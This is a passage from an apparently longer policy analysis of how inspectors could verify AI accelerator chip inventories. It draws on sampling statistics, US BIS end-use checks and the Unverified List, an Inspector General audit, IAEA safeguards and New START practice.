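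The first sample makes a large diversion very unlikely, and the second tests for a smaller one. If the operator had diverted 1,000 chips and could explain none of them, the chance of finding exactly one unresolved chip in the first 155 draws would be about 0.3 percent, compared with 7 percent at an honest site. But a diversion of 200 chips would give that result 32 percent of the time, so finding one unresolved chip makes a diversion of that size more likely than before. An honest site has an 86 percent chance of getting through 295 more draws without another unresolved chip, while a site that had lost 200 chips would have a chance of about 4 percent.

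These figures depend on operators being able to explain 95 percent of innocent absences. If they could explain only 57 percent, the share at the headquarters of the Department of Veterans Affairs, an honest site would have two or more unresolved chips in 450 draws more than half the time.

The fifth chip is still unexplained when the inquiry closes, so its entry should stay in the inventory, marked "unverified", and the operator should not be able to delete it. The inspecting body should also give the chip's serial number to the maker, which can report it if somebody sends the chip in for repair. The case reopens if the chip turns up in use elsewhere. Inspectors should also add up such cases over time. If an honest operator can explain 95 percent of its absences, the chance of four or more unresolved chips over four quarterly visits is only about 3 in 10,000. If it can explain only 57 percent,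 the chance is more than one in four.

If the second sample had produced another unresolved chip, the total would have exceeded the tolerance, and the inspecting body would have sent the formal request. The operator would then have had until day 45 to find evidence for both chips.

### How US officers rate an end-use check

After visiting a foreign buyer, a BIS officer recommends one of three ratings for the check, and a supervisor decides. A check is favorable if the buyer's use of the item fully complies with the license and the rules. It is unfavorable if there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion. It is unverified if the officer could not complete it, for instance because the buyer would not cooperate or because the officer could not find the company or determine what had happened to the item.

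| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both | 544 (80%) | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) | 676 |

These shares don't show how common diversion is, because BIS picks shipments that look risky. In its reply to the audit, the bureau said that almost 20 percent of the checks were not favorable, and called this proof that the checks work. But 94 of those 132 checks were unverified, meaning that BIS officers could not establish what happened.

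A site may be rated unverified because the company refused to open its warehouse, because its government would not let the officers in, or because it showed only 449 of 450 chips. A company's refusal is more suspicious than a government's. For accelerators, the unverified status should therefore apply first to the individual chip, and to the whole site only if unresolved discrepancies exceed the tolerance or the operator has prevented the check. The inspecting body should also record the reason next to the status.

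### Follow-up that nobody completed

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed all 132 unfavorable and unverified checks, along with 25 favorable ones. After an unfavorable check, staff must open an investigative lead, a file that can develop into a criminal or administrative case. They had not done so for 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that they should have.

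After an unverified check, staff must put the company on an internal Watch List so that its future license applications get extra scrutiny. BIS told the auditors that this step should take days.

| Time from closing the check to the Watch List | Companies |
|---|---|
| Timely | 26 |
| 60 to 180 days | 20 |
| 180 to 365 days | 10 |
| More than a year | 23 |
| Never | 15 |

The slowest addition took 706 days, and staff made 19 of the additions only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed the delays on its workload at the height of the new sanctions. During such a delay, a buyer whose goods nobody could locate could apply for another license without extra screening.

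Records were also incomplete. For 111 of the 157 checks, staff had left shipping papers or evidence from the visit out of the case system, and for seven they could not find even the officer's trip report. Supervisors sometimes chose the final rating without seeing the photographs. An earlier audit in 2020 found that some checks had stayed open for years because no supervisor had given a final rating.

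Formal cases take even longer. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the two years and had closed seven when the auditors counted. A case generally takes four to five years, according to the auditors. An accelerator may be obsolete by then, which is a good reason for an interim status that takes effect long before anyone proves a violation.

The auditors recommended that supervisors confirm the follow-up before closing a check, and that staff write down a reason whenever they decide against a recommended action. BIS accepted both recommendations. A chip inspectorate could build the same rules into its software, so that nobody could close a case with a required step still open.

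### The Unverified List

The Watch List is internal, but BIS also publishes an Unverified List, with the names and addresses of foreign companies it could not verify. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) to persons listed*, the online text of the rule, gives three examples of grounds for listing: the company cannot show what happened to the goods, nobody can find or contact it, or its government prevents the check. The reason must lie outside the US government's control, so BIS may not list a company because its own officer failed to make the check.

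Being put on the Unverified List is milder than a ban. The company loses license exceptions, which otherwise allow some exports without a license. Before it receives other shipments that don't need a license, it must sign a statement about the end use and agree to cooperate with checks on anything it received in the past five years. The stricter Entity List imposes license requirements and is meant for companies that BIS has specific grounds to restrict. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that BIS may use the Unverified List when it has too little evidence for the Entity List. The firm also gives the example of a buyer who can neither produce the goods for inspection nor document where they went. An unexplained missing accelerator would look the same to an officer.

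BIS removes a company from the list after completing a check and being satisfied with the result. If the company's government is preventing the check, BIS may accept another form of proof. The company can also request removal in writing, and a BIS official must reply in writing, but the rule sets no deadline. BIS removed some companies in January 2024, according to a Federal Register notice (2024).

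BIS has used the list sparingly. The audit found that staff listed none of the 29 companies with unverified checks in 2022 and 8 of the 65 in 2023. Listing is optional, but staff told the auditors they should have nominated 19 more. One of the 19 had ignored the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to be. The officer had recommended listing it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover for the omission.

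### Discrepancies and anomalies in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within a plant's records, between those records and the state's reports, or between either of these and what inspectors observe. It counts a discrepancy as resolved if there is an innocent cause or another satisfactory explanation. Unresolved discrepancies may lead inspectors to determine that material is "unaccountably missing".

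An anomaly is more serious. It is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or an issue that keeps the agency from drawing a conclusion about the state. Examples include a large difference in a plant's material balance, a refusal of access, tampering with IAEA equipment and a question that remains unresolved after follow-up. The glossary also includes failure to reach an inspection objective "regardless of the reason", so an anomaly does not imply guilt and can result from a state's delays.

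The IAEA tolerates small differences in at least one procedure. Every three months it sends states a list of international shipments that it cannot match with a receipt, leaving out amounts below about 0.002 of a significant quantity. A significant quantity is roughly what a first bomb might need. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, so the cutoff is about 16 grams. Baker's range for a serious violation starts at 10,000 chips, and the same fraction of that would be 20 chips. The IAEA uses the cutoff only to decide which transfers to list, not to excuse the loss of 16 grams.

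The IAEA can propose a special inspection when its other information is not enough. Such an inspection may go beyond the usual places and records. The state and the agency must consult at once, but the extra access still requires the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement allows the agency's Board of Governors to call on it to act without delay, even during a legal dispute, if the Board decides that the action is essential and urgent.

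The Board can also find that the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material. Without proof of diversion, it can then report the state, including to the UN Security Council, and take other measures. This removes much of the benefit a state would get from obstructing inspectors to hide evidence. It also puts honest states with poor records at risk, so the agreement requires the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board.

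### Consultation without a judge

New START, the US–Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026, had no agency above the two parties. Questions raised by inspections went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, where delegations from both countries met in private. The best-known dispute concerned submarine launchers and B-52H bombers that the United States had converted so they would no longer count under the treaty. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm the changes ruled out nuclear use, while the United States maintained that it had followed the treaty. They had not settled the dispute when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

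The commission let both governments explain themselves in private, but neither could force the other to answer. Two states that inspected each other's accelerators would face the same problem. They could agree in advance that any question still open after a fixed period goes to a neutral technical panel, or that disputed chips count as missing until inspectors see them.

### What protects the operator

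Confidentiality matters most at the beginning, when most alarms are likely to be false. The model safeguards agreement forbids the IAEA from publishing what it learns or passing it to any other state, organization or person. Specific information may go only to the Board and to staff who need it. BIS, by contrast, publishes its Unverified List because exporters need to know which buyers are on it. A chip inspectorate could keep a case confidential for the first 60 days and then tell licensing officials and chip sellers only if the site as a whole is unverified.

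The operator also has to know what the inspectors are asking. When the IAEA seeks additional access under its stricter protocol, it must give written notice of its reasons and planned activities, usually 24 hours ahead. If inspectors are already at the site for a routine or design inspection, the notice can be two hours or less. Chip inspectors could tell the operator that they want to resolve questions about returned modules, without listing the serial numbers they will check.

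States may ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets, but the arrangements must not prevent the agency from resolving its question. An AI company could similarly cover its screens and network diagrams, because an inspector does not need to see either to read a serial number.

Under the model agreement, a state can ask for consultations, take a question to the Board, and send most disputes to three arbitrators. If one side does not name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so neither side can block the tribunal. A finding that the agency could not verify the absence of diversion is exempt from arbitration, because a state could otherwise postpone the consequences by requesting it. Chip operators should likewise be able to appeal, but they should keep the "unverified" status while the appeal is pending.

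An inspecting body could also protect honest operators by promising to pay for the second sample if the unresolved discrepancies turn out to be within the tolerance. This would discourage the body from making unnecessary searches and give honest operators less reason to resist necessary ones. The IAEA similarly reimburses extraordinary expenses that arise from its specific requests if it has agreed to do so beforehand.

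Officials should word a closed case as carefully as an alarm. They should use "explained" only when inspectors have verified an innocent cause, not for a case dropped for lack of time.

### What protects the inspector

A diverter who cannot explain missing chips may still be able to delay by looking for documents, replacing the responsible manager, or asking for a meeting next month. Export Compliance Daily (2022) quotes a former Commerce official, Nikakhtar, as saying that China's Ministry of Commerce routinely constrained US end-use checks and sometimes allowed officers only half a day.

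In October 2022, BIS introduced two deadlines for checks. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, BIS would begin the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if a check had not taken place within 60 days of the request. If the company's government was to blame, BIS would begin the process of adding the company to the Entity List after a further 60 days. The deadlines depended on whether the check had taken place, even if the parties were still discussing it.

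An inspecting body for chips needs the same kind of default. On day 60, every unresolved chip should become "unverified" without an official having to sign anything, unless somebody produces evidence. The clock should stop only for delays that the operator did not cause. If the maker has not answered by day 10, the inspecting body should follow up with the maker and mark the chip "awaiting confirmation".

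The default must also penalize the operator, or the operator will still benefit from delay. An unverified chip could count against the operator's allowance for unconfirmed absences. If a whole site is unverified, it could need individual approval to receive new chips, much as companies on the Unverified List lose license exceptions. That requirement could end as soon as inspectors complete a satisfactory check, whatever the reason for the earlier failure.

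### Automatic consequences or discretion

The case for automatic consequences is strong where the US audit found omissions. The rules required staff to put unverified buyers on the Watch List, but staff missed or delayed most of the entries. Letting officials choose the consequence also exposes them to pressure, particularly when the operator is a large employer or an ally, whereas a fixed consequence, like a published tolerance, applies equally to rivals and allies.

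Automatic consequences can also change how companies behave. Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that the link between the two US lists had led affected Chinese companies to contact American officials and seek checks. The report relies on anonymous people briefed on the matter and describes the first weeks after the change, but the effect is plausible because a company that wants to avoid the Entity List has a reason to press its own government to permit checks.

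The main objection to a fixed rule is that it can punish companies for what their government does. *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the restrictions would escalate whether the company or its government had prevented the check. BIS had acknowledged in the Federal Register in 2013 that checks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the buyer's cooperation. Another note on JD Supra reports that some Chinese companies blamed their government's policies for the failed checks. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether such an explanation was true or just an excuse.

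For chips, false alarms are a second objection to penalizing every unresolved discrepancy. If inspectors made 2,000 visits a year to honest sites and drew 155 chips at each, and operators could explain 95 percent of absences, about 150 visits would end in a penalty. If operators could explain only 57 percent, about 970 would. Inspectors who knew this might start to accept weak explanations to spare operators they believed to be honest, and a diverter would benefit from the same leniency. BIS raised a related worry that numerical targets for checks would push officers to hurry through them.

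It seems best to automate the procedural steps and leave punishment to human judgment. The deadlines, the "unverified" status, the enlarged sample after an alarm and the temporary limits on new chips would apply automatically. Fines, a public accusation or a permanent ban would require a finding by people who had read the operator's reply. Officials could depart from the automatic steps only if they recorded the reason under their own names, so that a later auditor could tell a deliberate exception from an oversight.
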